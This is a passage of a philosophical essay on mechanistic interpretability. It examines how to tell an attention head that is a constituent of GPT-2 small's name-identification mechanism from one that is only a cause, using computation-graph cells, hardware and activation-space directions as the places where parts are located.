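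The counts of three heads and 26 heads rest on different boundaries, so the smaller does not correct the larger. He and colleagues swapped outputs only at the last token, so their smallest set could not include any head acting at the second "John", whatever it contributes. They measured which heads carry the answer at the end of the sentence, while Wang and colleagues wanted to trace the route from the names to the answer.

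### What counts as naming the right person

We need to define the phenomenon before asking when it starts. The logit difference compares "Mary" only with "John". Whatever makes the model likely to predict a name tends to raise both logits, so its effect on the difference largely cancels. Wang and colleagues also chose their average outputs to preserve the sentence's grammar, which puts the general tendency to predict a name in what Mackie calls the causal field. If the phenomenon were that the model writes "Mary" rather than anything else, the heads that produce this tendency would become candidates too.

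The success rate can also change with the definition. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7 per cent for GPT-2 small on this task. The lower figure may come from the scoring, since it is harder for "Mary" to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary than to score higher than "John" alone.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, say that a task consists of a range of prompts, a rule for the right answer and a measure of success. They then asked whether the circuit also explains the model's mistakes. On 26,000 new prompts, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.3 per cent of those the model got right, but on only 14 per cent of the 225 the model got wrong. Adding 63 more head-position combinations to the circuit raised agreement on the wrong answers to 75 per cent and lowered agreement on the right ones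 by 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure never raised agreement on the wrong answers above 41 per cent.

Head 0.1 is among the additions, this time for what it does at "Mary" rather than at the second "John". So we can leave this activity off the list if the phenomenon is that the model picks the right name, but we have good reason to include it if the phenomenon is that the model picks a name, right or wrong. The exact figures depend on how the outputs are replaced. When Zhang and colleagues used outputs from another prompt instead of averages, the original circuit matched 41 per cent of the mistakes, and the additions raised this to 61 per cent.

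### Four readings of one sentence

A full definition of the task still leaves open when the phenomenon begins and ends. "The model names the right person" can refer to at least four things:

- the final logits, as a single event
- the whole process that leads from the prompt to the logits
- the model's standing capacity to get such sentences right
- the writing of an answer over several tokens

To compare them, let steps 0 to 11 of a forward pass be the 12 layers, and let step 12 be the conversion to logits. Head 0.1 acts at the second "John" in step 0, and head 9.9 acts at the final "to" in step 9. Suppose the model answers "Mary and left". This takes three passes of 13 steps each, not counting what the software does between passes.

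| The phenomenon is | It lasts for | Head 0.1 (Duplicate Token) | Head 9.9 (Name Mover) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the final logits | step 12 | outside, at most a cause | outside, at most a cause |
| the process from prompt to logits | steps 0 to 12 | inside, may be a constituent | inside, may be a constituent |
| the standing capacity | as long as the weights stay the same | falls within that time, but is not a constituent | falls within that time, but is not a constituent |
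| the writing of a three-token answer | steps 0 to 38 | inside, may be a constituent | inside, may be a constituent |

If the phenomenon is the final logits, every head in the model is at most a cause, because the last layer finishes before the logits are computed in step 12. If the phenomenon is the process that produces the logits, every head is part of it at every position, including heads that do nothing for the task.

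The model has the capacity even when nobody is running it, so no set of activities is necessary for the capacity, and the second clause of Harbecke's definition fails. The covering clause also fails, because one forward pass takes up only a tiny part of the time the model has the capacity.

Whether a head's activity is part of writing the answer or a cause of it depends on where the writing starts. If we say it starts only once "Mary" is on the page, at step 13, then what both heads did in the first pass would already be over and could only be a cause of the writing. Head 9.9 would still act within the writing at step 22, at a new position.

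### What kind of thing a phenomenon is

Kaiser and Krickel set three requirements for an account of constitutive phenomena. It should fit what scientists actually explain, distinguish constitutive from causal explanation, and treat phenomena as the kind of thing a mechanism can constitute, which means they need parts in space and time.

The final logits are what Kaiser and Krickel would call an end state, like the contracted state of a muscle. They object that an end state comes after its mechanism, so the mechanism can only have caused it, and the supposedly constitutive explanation is really causal. This is a good objection if one wants to know what naming the person consists in, but it doesn't matter if one only wants to know what produced the logits. Treating the logits as the phenomenon suits that second purpose well, because its boundaries are exact and the logits are what the experiments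 measure.

Kaiser and Krickel argue against treating the phenomenon as a capacity, on the grounds that a disposition is explained by other dispositions. A glass is fragile because the bonds between its molecules are breakable. If we mention bonds that actually break, we are explaining the breaking, not the fragility. By the same argument, GPT-2's capacity is explained by what heads 0.1 and 9.9 are *able* to do, which their weights determine. The natural constituents of the capacity would then be the weights, which are standing conditions for the process. Kaiser and Krickel concede that this reading works if mechanisms can contain dispositions, and Couch's account is already about capacities. The reading also suits general claims such as "GPT-2 small can do this". But ablation and patching intervene in particular runs, so they directly test the exercise of the capacity.

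Kaiser and Krickel take a constitutive phenomenon to be an "object-involving occurrent", which is an object together with a process, event or state that it is engaged in, such as a muscle fibre contracting or a mouse finding its way through a maze. GPT-2 small computing logits from a prompt fits this description, and so does GPT-2 small generating three tokens.

Kaiser and Krickel insist that the object whose behaviour we are explaining is not the mechanism. The mouse, not its spatial memory mechanism, navigates the maze. This matters for transformers because people often say that the circuit does the task. If the circuit is the whole whose behaviour we are explaining, then being part of the whole just means being in the circuit, so we can't use the part-whole requirement to decide which heads belong there. They find the same circularity in Craver's account if the system S is the mechanism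 itself. Taking the model as the object avoids the circularity, but then every head meets the requirement, because every head is part of the model.

Kaiser and Krickel are also more lenient about space than Harbecke. Every component must be active during the phenomenon, but only most of them have to lie inside the object, because a neuron's firing also involves ions outside the neuron. (They disagree with each other about whether a component could be outside the whole time.) This makes little difference for a single forward pass, but it matters for the written answer, because software outside the network picks each token and feeds it back in. Kaiser and Krickel could count that software as an outside component. Under the inclusion condition, including the software in the mechanism requires extending the phenomenon to cover it, and leaving it out creates a gap between passes that the covering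 clause doesn't allow.

The written answer has the advantage that users see it. But all the names in Wang and colleagues' prompts are single tokens, so their circuit covers only the first token of the answer. Later passes reuse the keys and values stored from the prompt instead of running head 0.1 at the second "John" again.

A second group of philosophers starts from inputs and outputs. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, proposed that experiments on mechanisms involve three variables and not two. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, take up this idea with a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. The touch is the input, the backward movement is the output, and the phenomenon is the process that connects them. The input and the output themselves "lie outside the process". (They go on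 to propose that a mechanism's parts are whatever lies causally between the two.)

Kaiser and Krickel reject a view that sounds similar, on which the phenomenon consists of the input event plus the output event. On that view, the mechanism would occur between the two events and so would not be part of the phenomenon. This objection doesn't apply to Craver and colleagues, because their phenomenon includes what happens between input and output. The two accounts agree on the main point, that the thing to explain is a process, but differ over whether it always needs an object. Craver and colleagues give the example of riverbank erosion, in which no single object does the eroding.

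Applied to GPT-2, the input-output view puts the prompt before the phenomenon and the logits after it. A clear benefit is that this gives a principled reason to call a word in the prompt a cause and an attention head a possible part, even when the two have equally large effects. It also excludes the final logits from the phenomenon, although another of the four readings treats them as the whole phenomenon.

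An input and an output are not enough to identify a process, though. Kaiser and Krickel point out that neuroscientists want to explain the characteristic pattern of electrical current in a neuron's firing, which isn't determined by the stimulus and the effect on neighbouring cells. Similarly, the ten Pythia runs give nearly the same answers but use different numbers of heads. A regularity theorist can treat the different sets of heads as alternatives joined by "or", provided she accepts that the phenomenon is the same in all ten models.

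Wang and colleagues ask how the model gets from the sentence to the name, so the process seems the right choice. This choice has two drawbacks. First, inclusion no longer excludes any head. The circuit takes in only about 1.1 per cent of all combinations of a head and a position, so the requirement of a minimally sufficient condition has to exclude the rest. Second, the covering clause becomes hard to satisfy, because the circuit has heads in every layer except layer 1, and no listed part is active during that step. At least here, the unmet clause reflects a real omission, because the MLPs that Wang and colleagues left out do affect the answer.

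### Boundaries drawn after the fact

None of the four readings separates head 0.1 from head 9.9. To count one head as a cause and the other as a constituent, a researcher has to define the phenomenon as starting partway through the pass. The most serious mistake tends to happen at this step.

Suppose a researcher believes that the Name Movers are the real mechanism. After seeing the ablation results, she describes the phenomenon as "choosing between the two names" and starts it at layer 7, where the first S-Inhibition Heads act. This puts head 9.9 inside the phenomenon and makes head 0.1 only a cause. A colleague who cares more about the Duplicate Token Heads describes the phenomenon as "noticing the repeated name and giving the other one" and starts it at layer 0, which puts both heads inside. Each can report that the inclusion condition supports their view, but it was bound to, because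 each chose a starting layer that fit that view.

Effect size can't settle the dispute, since a cause can have as large an effect as a part can. When Wang and colleagues removed head 0.1 from a circuit that already lacked the other two Duplicate Token Heads, the logit difference fell by 1.30. It fell by 0.36 when they removed head 9.9 from the intact circuit.

Mechanists use the phenomenon to decide which parts belong to the mechanism. Craver and colleagues define every mechanism relative to what it does. If a researcher uses the parts she already favours to decide what the phenomenon is, her reasoning is circular, and the inclusion condition only reproduces her choice.

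A reader can often tell from the paper alone whether the boundary was chosen to fit the components. One check is to restate the boundary without mentioning any component or layer. "From the arrival of the prompt to the logits" passes, but "from layer 7" fails unless there is a reason to start there that is unrelated to which heads layer 7 contains. Another check is to apply the boundary to components that the paper doesn't focus on. Starting at layer 7 makes the Induction Heads in layers 5 and 6 causes rather than parts, and it makes all 60 heads in layers 7 to 11 candidate parts. If the paper still lists the Induction Heads as parts, it applies the boundary selectively.

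Wording can also show that a writer is using "the prediction" in two senses. Someone who writes that head 0.1 "influences the prediction" while head 9.9 "is part of the prediction" may mean the final logits in the first case and the process that produces them in the second.

The best evidence that a boundary was set before testing is a dated record. He and colleagues describe a circuit as something that researchers select and then report, and they measured how misleading this can be. Of 855 false claims that one head fewer would be enough, 151 were accepted when judged by estimates from the same search that had proposed the heads. A stricter statistical test accepted such claims in 0.1 per cent of its runs. In a further set of audits, He and colleagues registered each claim, its threshold, the candidate heads and the expected cost before testing, and they certified 220 of 223 claims. These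 claims were all about how many heads are enough, not where a phenomenon begins, but recording a boundary would add only one line. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) have already preregistered a replication of a patching result on this circuit.

Changing a boundary after seeing results can be justified. Zhang and colleagues widened the phenomenon to include the model's errors, which brought in dozens of new activities. Their reason, that an explanation of a model's behaviour should cover its mistakes, doesn't favour any particular head. They also tested the larger circuit on prompts they hadn't used in the search, where it could have failed. Similarly, if the researcher who starts at layer 7 showed that information about the repeated name first reaches the final "to" at that layer, she would have a reason to say that the choosing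 starts there, and she could test that claim on new prompts.

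## Choosing the space and time in which parts are located

Harbecke developed the inclusion condition with rats and receptors in mind, and these have only one kind of location. An attention head has at least three:

- a place in the computation graph, the map of which calculations feed into which, with layer and token position as coordinates
- a place in the hardware, namely the circuits on a chip that do the head's arithmetic, during the fraction of a second this takes
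- a place in the space of activations, in which every possible state of the residual stream is a point and the head's output is a step from one point to another

"Inside the phenomenon" means something different under each choice of space and time. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, the Name Mover that raises the logit of "Mary", is a convenient test case.

### Layers and positions as coordinates

The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, or 15 with the marker that researchers often put at the start of a text. Those 15 positions and 12 layers form a grid of 180 cells, and with 12 heads in each cell there are 2,160 head outputs. If we count from zero, head 9.9 writes at layer 9 and position 14, the final "to". Head 0.1 signals the repeated name at layer 0 and position 10.

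In the graph, a phenomenon is a set of cells, and a head's activity lies inside the phenomenon if the head's cell belongs to that set. The process from prompt to logits includes all 180 cells, so head 9.9 is inside it. If the phenomenon started at layer 10, head 9.9 would be outside. The main advantage of this reading is that anyone who knows the architecture will get the same answer.

An attention head can read from one position and write at another, so locating it requires a convention. Head 9.9, for example, writes at position 14 but gets the name from "Mary" at position 2. If we define the phenomenon as what happens at the last token, the head is inside it if we locate the head where it writes, and partly outside if the head's region includes the position it reads from. Locating heads where they write is simpler, and it treats whatever a head reads as input from elsewhere.

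The graph also orders the cells. Of the other 2,159 head outputs, 1,620 are upstream of head 9.9 at the final "to" (all those in layers 0 to 8), and 24 are downstream of it (those in layers 10 and 11 at the same position). The remaining 515 are neither. For example, head 11.2 at "Mary" and head 9.9 at "to" can't affect each other.

This upstream-to-downstream order has the properties of time that matter most here. Nothing affects what is upstream of it, the order is transitive, and every physical run must respect it on any chip. But the order has no durations. Adding a layer that did nothing would make a phenomenon that spans the whole pass one layer "longer" without any real change. The inclusion condition still works without durations because it depends only on whether one region contains another, but a phrase like "active for most of the phenomenon" becomes meaningless.

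Token position is a poor stand-in for time. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) notes that transformers process the positions of a sequence in parallel during training. A model can also process a whole prompt in one pass at inference. Position corresponds to order in time only when the model generates text, one pass per token.

Layer number isn't an exact measure of time either. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, point out that Pythia models run a layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, while GPT-2 runs the heads first and then the MLP. Pythia's first MLP therefore depends only on the token at its own position, whereas GPT-2's first MLP can also use information that the first layer's heads moved from other positions. Since a layer is two successive steps in GPT-2 but one in Pythia, comparisons between them should count steps rather than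 layers. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, and a 24-layer Pythia model both have 24 steps.

### Running the layers in a different order

Experiments that reorder layers raise a more serious doubt. If swapping two layers leaves the model's answers unchanged, it seems odd to insist that one came first.

Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, including GPT-2 small, without retraining. The altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of the original prediction accuracy, although changing the first layer was catastrophic. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than removing one. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some operations commute, meaning they give the same result in either order, but add that this needs further experiments.

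A small example shows when layers commute. Suppose the residual stream holds three numbers and starts as (1, 0, 0). Layer F adds twice the first number to the second, and layer G adds three times the first number to the third. In either order the stream ends at (1, 2, 3), because neither layer reads what the other writes. If G instead adds three times the *second* number to the third, F followed by G gives (1, 2, 6), but G followed by F gives (1, 2, 0).

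Real models contain both kinds of pair. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) ran the middle layers of the 32-layer model Llama2-7B in reverse, in random order, and in parallel with their results averaged. Performance declined gradually in most cases. It fell fastest on mathematical and abstract reasoning, and running the layers in parallel failed badly on a set of mathematical word problems. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre one made performance collapse faster than any other change did, so the middle layers do different things even where their order matters little.

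*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) separates these two questions. "Replacement" copies one layer's weights over another's, which tests whether the first can do the second's job. "Interchange" swaps the two layers' positions, which tests whether their order matters. Garcia measured how much each change altered the model's next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. In the models tested, interchange never altered them more than replacement did. In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, the divergence after replacement was below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 pairs of neighbouring layers and 2.60 for the remaining pair, the first two layers.

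These results are compatible with each forward pass having a definite order, even if a different order would have produced the same output. We need only that order to say what lies inside the phenomenon. The experiments do undermine the inference from "upstream" to "has an effect". In the toy example, F runs before G in both versions but affects G only in the second. We can tell from the architecture which outputs *could* affect which others, but we need experiments to find out which ones do.

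Experiments of this kind may help to place a boundary. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports repeating and skipping every possible block of neighbouring layers in a pretrained model. Accuracy collapsed when a block included layers from both before and after layer 6, while skipping layers past layer 25 made little difference. The similarity between the layers' activations also changed sharply at layer 6. These results give a reason to place the start of a phenomenon at layer 6 that doesn't depend on which attention heads a researcher favours.

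In some newer designs, called looped models, the stream passes through the same layers more than once, so a layer no longer has a single place in the order. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) gives the example of a 48-layer model run twice, in which the third layer acts at depths 3 and 51. If the phenomenon is the first loop, one activity of that layer is inside it and the other is outside. Harbecke's definition still works here because it applies to activities, not components, but we can't simply say that "layer 3 is a part".

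In *Library of Layers (LoL)* (Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues, 2026), a small router chooses the next layer from a shared library during the run, separately for each window of neighbouring tokens. A model trained on ten languages used the same layers in different orders for different languages. Other models learned five strategies for solving sudoku puzzles or mazes. In these models, a path fixes which layers run, in what order, and how much each one's output counts. When Rahmani and colleagues forced a model onto the path typical of one strategy, it used that strategy nearly every time. In such a model, "from layer 7 onwards" has no definite meaning, though "from step 7 onwards" does. The explanation also needs the order in which the layers ran, which a list of the layers that took part would leave out.

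### Chips and seconds

In the hardware, parts are located in ordinary space and time, so the inclusion condition applies literally. The activity of head 9.9 is then whatever happens in the circuits that multiply its weights by the numbers in the residual stream.

It's hard to draw a physical region around a single attention head. Software usually computes all 12 heads of a layer in one large multiplication, and the circuits that do this for layer 9 may have done it for layer 0 a moment earlier. Head 0.1 and head 9.9 can therefore be in the same place at different times, although they are far apart in the computational graph.

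Servers also process many requests at once, which is called batching. Fetching the weights from memory takes time, so the server uses them on several people's texts each time it fetches them. It stacks the residual streams of these texts into one table and multiplies the whole table by the weights. The first 15 rows might come from the sentence about Mary and John, and the next 200 from another user's question about a recipe.

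Large models are often too big for one chip, so engineers divide them across several. They can split the layers into stages, with the early layers on one chip and the late layers on another. While the second chip runs the late layers on our sentence, the first is already running the early layers on the stranger's. *SkipPipe* (2025) describes a way to train models divided like this in which data may skip stages or visit them in a different order. Engineers can also split each layer's weights across several chips, which each do part of the computation and then combine their results.

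This makes inclusion easy to satisfy and the covering clause very hard. If the phenomenon's region is every chip involved for the length of the pass, head 9.9 is certainly inside it. But the mechanism then has to fill that region, including circuits that are idle or processing other users' text. While the numbers for our sentence travel from one chip to the next, no head is working on it, so the mechanism must also include the cable.

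### Strangers in the same batch

The stranger's text can affect ours in practice, although in principle each row of a matrix multiplication's result depends only on its own row of the input. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this effect to rounding.

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order of addition depends on how many rows there are. With many rows, each of the chip's cores can sum whole rows by itself. With only a few, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial sums. In one demonstration, Thinking Machines multiplied a row by a large matrix,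 first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The two results differed by as much as 1,669. The sums had 4,096 terms, some as large as a million.

The main experiment generated 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each 1,000 tokens long, with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The temperature was 0, which means the model always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. Instead, there were 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

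The researchers then rewrote the low-level programs so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size. All 1,000 completions came out identical. The new programs ran more slowly, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers in a separate test with a smaller model.

So a stranger's request can run on the same chips at the same time as ours and change what the model writes for us. Nobody would count that request as part of the naming of Mary, but it isn't obvious what excludes it.

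We could shrink the region to the circuits that handle our own rows only by using knowledge of the graph, because nothing about a circuit identifies a row as ours. We know which rows are ours because we know which calculations lead from our prompt to our logits.

Harbecke's first clause excludes the stranger in some cases. "Mary" usually leads "John" by a wide margin, which rounding errors are very unlikely to overturn, so the batch size is redundant and a minimally sufficient condition leaves it out. At the 103rd token of the Feynman text, however, two continuations were evidently almost tied. The prompt and the weights don't guarantee "Queens" by themselves, and a sufficient set of conditions may have to include the batch size. Even so, the stranger's *words* are redundant. Thinking Machines stresses that no information leaks between requests, and any other text that filled the batch in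 the same way would have had the same effect.

The remaining candidate is batch size, which passes the non-redundancy test in the Feynman case and is present throughout the pass. The best reason to exclude it is that it doesn't depend on our prompt. It depends on how busy the server is, and the server sets it before the pass begins. Setting the batch size can therefore be a cause of "Queens", but the size itself is a background condition during the pass, like gravity during a bicycle ride.

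None of these reasons comes from the inclusion condition. This is especially clear in the rewritten programs, where the strangers' rows stay in place and only their influence disappears. The question doesn't arise in the graph of our forward pass, because that graph has no cell for a stranger's text. People who immediately dismiss the neighbours are probably already using the graph.

Clock time on the hardware puts more events in order than the graph does, but it never reverses the graph's order. For example, Thinking Machines mentions that software may process a long prompt in several parts. The last layer can then finish with an early token before the first layer has started on a late one, although in the graph neither event comes before the other.

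### Directions in activation space

We can treat the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream at a given position as a point in a 768-dimensional space. Many interpretability researchers think a model stores a piece of information, such as which name occurred twice, as a direction in this space. They call such a direction a feature.

Williams and colleagues warn that people use "feature" both for something inside the model and for the thing in the world that it represents. Only the first can be inside a phenomenon in the sense needed here. For example, a model's direction for the Golden Gate Bridge could be inside the phenomenon, but the bridge itself could not.

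A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to superposition. When a model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, it stores them in directions that are only roughly at right angles. The features then interfere with each other somewhat, and many of them share the same neurons.

It already works in two dimensions. Point three features in the directions

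$$(1, 0), \quad (-0.5, 0.87), \quad (-0.5, -0.87)$$

which are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, multiply the stream by its direction, entry by entry, add up the products, and treat negative totals as zero. If only the second feature is active, the stream is (−0.5, 0.87). Reading the second feature gives 1, as it should, and the other two both give −0.5, which counts as zero. But if the second and third features are both active, the stream is (−1, 0), and each of them reads as 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement works well as long as the features are rarely active together.

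If a feature's location in this space is the set of numbers that carry it, nearly all features at a given position have the same location, because each is spread over most of the 768 numbers. On the thin notion of parthood, these features would all be parts of one another, so inclusion could not tell them apart.

We could instead say that one direction is part of a larger space of directions, as a line is part of a plane. Head 9.9 can only write within 64 of the 768 dimensions, so some directions clearly lie inside its range and others don't. But this kind of parthood violates the classical mereology that Harbecke relies on, in which anything that overlaps the fusion of two things must overlap at least one of them. If two lines cross at right angles, the smallest space that contains both is a plane. The plane also contains the diagonal between them, which meets each line only at the point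 where they cross. So neither the plane nor any other space is a fusion of the two lines. The covering clause refers to the fusion of the constituents' instances, which may not exist here.

If we use the plane anyway, the covering clause becomes too easy to satisfy. In the example with three features, any two span the whole plane, so a list that leaves out the third still "covers" everything. In GPT-2 small, 768 linearly independent features would cover the entire stream at a position, however many others were active there. The heads have the same problem, since 144 heads with 64 dimensions each give 9,216 dimensions in total, twelve times the stream's 768.

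The better solution is to use directions to define types and the graph to locate their instances. In Harbecke's terms, a feature is then a type such as "having a stream that points strongly in this direction", and its instances are the cells where that is true. Two features in superposition can share a cell and still be different types. We can use the inclusion condition to check whether the cell lies inside the phenomenon, but we need the requirement of a minimally sufficient condition to determine which of the cell's features contribute to the phenomenon.

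### Features that span several layers

Even so, some features don't fit into one cell. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, trained a second network to imitate a language model's MLPs using features that people can interpret more easily. They call it a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The imitated output at layer $\ell$ is

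$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}$$

where $a^k$ lists how active each feature that reads at layer $k$ is, and $W^{k \to \ell}$ turns this into a contribution at layer $\ell$.

In GPT-2 small, a feature of this kind that reads at layer 3 could write at nine layers, from 3 to 11. If the phenomenon is the whole process from prompt to logits, the feature lies inside it. If the phenomenon starts at layer 5, two of the nine contributions are outside it and seven are inside. Splitting at the boundary works well for groups of heads, but it works less well for this feature because all nine contributions follow from one number calculated at layer 3. In an ordinary run, the seven inside therefore never vary independently of the two outside.

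The feature may also not be in the original model at all. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model led to the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts, excluding those that were easy for the original. They can add corrections that make the match exact for a single prompt, but they warn that the two networks may still use different mechanisms. They therefore altered individual features and checked whether the original model responded as predicted, which it mostly did.

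The LessWrong post *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that a transcoder can put part of a process in the wrong layer. The researchers built a small network by hand to compute whether exactly one of *a* and *b* is true and exactly one of *c* and *d* is true. Its first layer compares the members of each pair, and its second layer combines the results. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. The transcoder reproduced the network perfectly without using any second-layer features, because its first-layer features had become a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. Anyone who relied on the transcoder to locate the process would place all of it in the first layer, although the network can't get the answer without its second-layer neuron.

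The evidence for the same fault in real models is weaker, since nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas transcoders that kept each feature to one layer had active features spread evenly across layers. The researchers also suggest a test for whether successive layers build up one feature together or carry out separate steps. If what the early layer writes is nearly at right angles to what the later layer writes, the early layer has computed something different, which the later one then uses. We should then count two parts, each with its own cell, rather than one part spread over both layers. Ablating the layer in question in the original model is a useful check on the result.

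### Physical mechanisms or mechanism sketches

Choosing between the graph and the chip also means taking a side on whether a neural network is a mechanism. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) sets out an objection to treating it as one. Strict mechanists want an explanation to specify every relevant part and operation. A description of a network leaves out nearly everything about the machine that runs it, and the network's "neurons" are usually numbers in a matrix, not physical units. Strict mechanists would therefore consider the description only a mechanism sketch, an outline that lacks the structural details.

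One can answer that a forward pass is a physical event, and that ablating a head changes what happens in the hardware. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes this view and requires the field's explanations to be made up of real, physical entities. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as they would study organisms, though the components they mean can be circuits or distributed representations and needn't be hardware. The Feynman experiment also supports the physical view, because no description that leaves out the chips can explain why 8 answers in 1,000 gave "New York City".

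However, most questions about networks can be answered without mentioning the hardware. Head 9.9 attends to "Mary" whether GPT-2 runs on a laptop or in a data centre, and an explanation that mentioned the laptop would cover fewer cases and explain them no better. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) places the field's work at the algorithmic level, which concerns the steps of a computation and not the material that carries them out. Rabiza accepts that networks are sketches in this sense, but argues that a sketch is usually enough.

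A sketch can still have parts with locations. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) includes relations in space and time in its definition of a mechanism, and describes networks as having a "virtual substrate". Rabiza quotes the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini on Turing machines, which exist only as mathematical definitions but have a tape and a device that moves along it one square at a time. A transformer's parts can likewise be located on its grid of layers and positions. Vilas and colleagues also caution that making a description more abstract doesn't make the thing described bigger. This matters for inclusion because when a researcher switches from describing neurons to describing a circuit, the region may stay the same.

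The sketch view seems to fit the inclusion condition better, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Harbecke's conclusion that a phenomenon can be identical with its mechanism depends on his regions being regions of physical space-time. If a phenomenon and its mechanism fill the same cells of the graph, we can conclude only that they have the same place in the computation.

The graph is the right choice for explaining how GPT-2 small gets from the sentence to "Mary". To find out what information head 9.9 passes on, we also need directions, each tied to a cell. An engineer who wants to know why one prompt got two different answers, or why a model runs badly on a phone, has to look at the hardware. Rabiza concedes that the mechanistic approach usually misses hardware effects like these.

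A researcher should keep to one reading for the whole argument. If she leaves out the stranger's request because it has no cell in the graph, but counts the chip's memory as a part because it sits next to the circuits that run head 9.9, she has used two different spaces. By switching between them, she could justify almost any list of parts.

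## Classing upstream layers that are both parts and causes

If the process of naming the right person runs from the prompt to the logits, S-Inhibition head 8.6 and Name Mover head 9.9, one layer later, both lie inside it. Head 8.6 affects what head 9.9 does, so it is both a candidate part of the process and a cause of something that happens in it. These two descriptions seem to conflict, since a cause has to be distinct from its effect. The usual solution is to say more precisely what an upstream part causes.

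### Causing a later part without causing the whole

Craver and colleagues use the example of an action potential, the brief electrical pulse with which a nerve cell signals. The voltage across the cell's membrane rises, peaks and falls. The rise causes the peak and the fall, but it doesn't cause the action potential, because the action potential includes the rise and the rise would have to cause itself. The action potential doesn't cause the rise either, because it would then contain its own effect.

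Suppose the pulse lasts two milliseconds and the rise takes up the first half-millisecond. The rise can cause what happens in the remaining one and a half milliseconds because it doesn't overlap them. It can't cause the whole pulse, because it overlaps the pulse as one of its parts. Similarly, head 8.6 acts at step 8 of a process that lasts from step 0 to step 12, so it can cause what happens in steps 9 to 12 but not the whole process.

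Experiments in which a part seems to act on its whole, or a whole on its part, don't require a cause that overlaps its effect. Craver and colleagues reinterpret such experiments by asking at which stage the researcher intervened and at which stage she measured. Suppose she ablates head 8.6 and the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrinks. She intervened at step 8 and measured the logits at step 12, so she found that an earlier stage affects a later one. The same is true if she changes the names in the prompt and head 8.6 then writes something different, because she changed the input and measured at step 8.

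Anyone who adopts this solution can no longer say that head 8.6 "causes the naming", even as shorthand. The phrase would be acceptable in Lewis's derivative sense of causation, but using that sense brings back the conflict.

### Krickel's temporal parts

Krickel turns the same idea into a definition. If the phenomenon is a mouse navigating the water maze, its temporal parts are the same mouse navigating for shorter periods. Its spatial parts are smaller things inside the mouse that are active while it navigates. A component's activity is constitutively relevant exactly when

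- it is a spatial part of the phenomenon,
- some temporal part of the phenomenon causes it, and
- some temporal part of the phenomenon is an effect of it.

Suppose an experimenter puts the mouse into the pool at time 1, its hippocampus generates a map at time 3, and the mouse reaches the platform at time 4. If she had put the mouse in somewhere else, its hippocampus would have been active differently. If its hippocampus had been active differently, the mouse might have reached the platform later. The hippocampus therefore meets all three conditions. The stomach is also active at time 3, but it isn't affected by the starting point and doesn't affect the swim. Krickel allows for exceptions in individual mice. If one mouse's weak stomach growls whenever the mouse moves fast, and the growling alters its movements, then the growling is relevant to that mouse's swim, though not to how mice navigate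 in general.

These conditions concern what would have happened in one particular swim, which nobody can repeat. Krickel suggests comparing mice that are similar enough instead. The definition is easier to apply to a forward pass, because a researcher can run the same prompt through the same weights again and change only one head.

For the naming of "Mary", the object is GPT-2 small, and the temporal parts are the whole model at work during, say, steps 0 to 7 or steps 9 to 12. Head 8.6 at the final "to" is a spatial part, and there is good evidence that earlier stages affect it. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced heads' outputs with their outputs on prompts containing three unrelated names, first one head at a time and then in pairs. Each pair combined one of the four S-Inhibition heads with one of the nine Duplicate Token, Induction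 and Previous Token Heads. In all 36 pairs, replacing both heads caused a smaller loss than the two separate losses added together, by up to half a logit. This is expected if the S-Inhibition heads depend on information from the others, because without it they have less to pass on.

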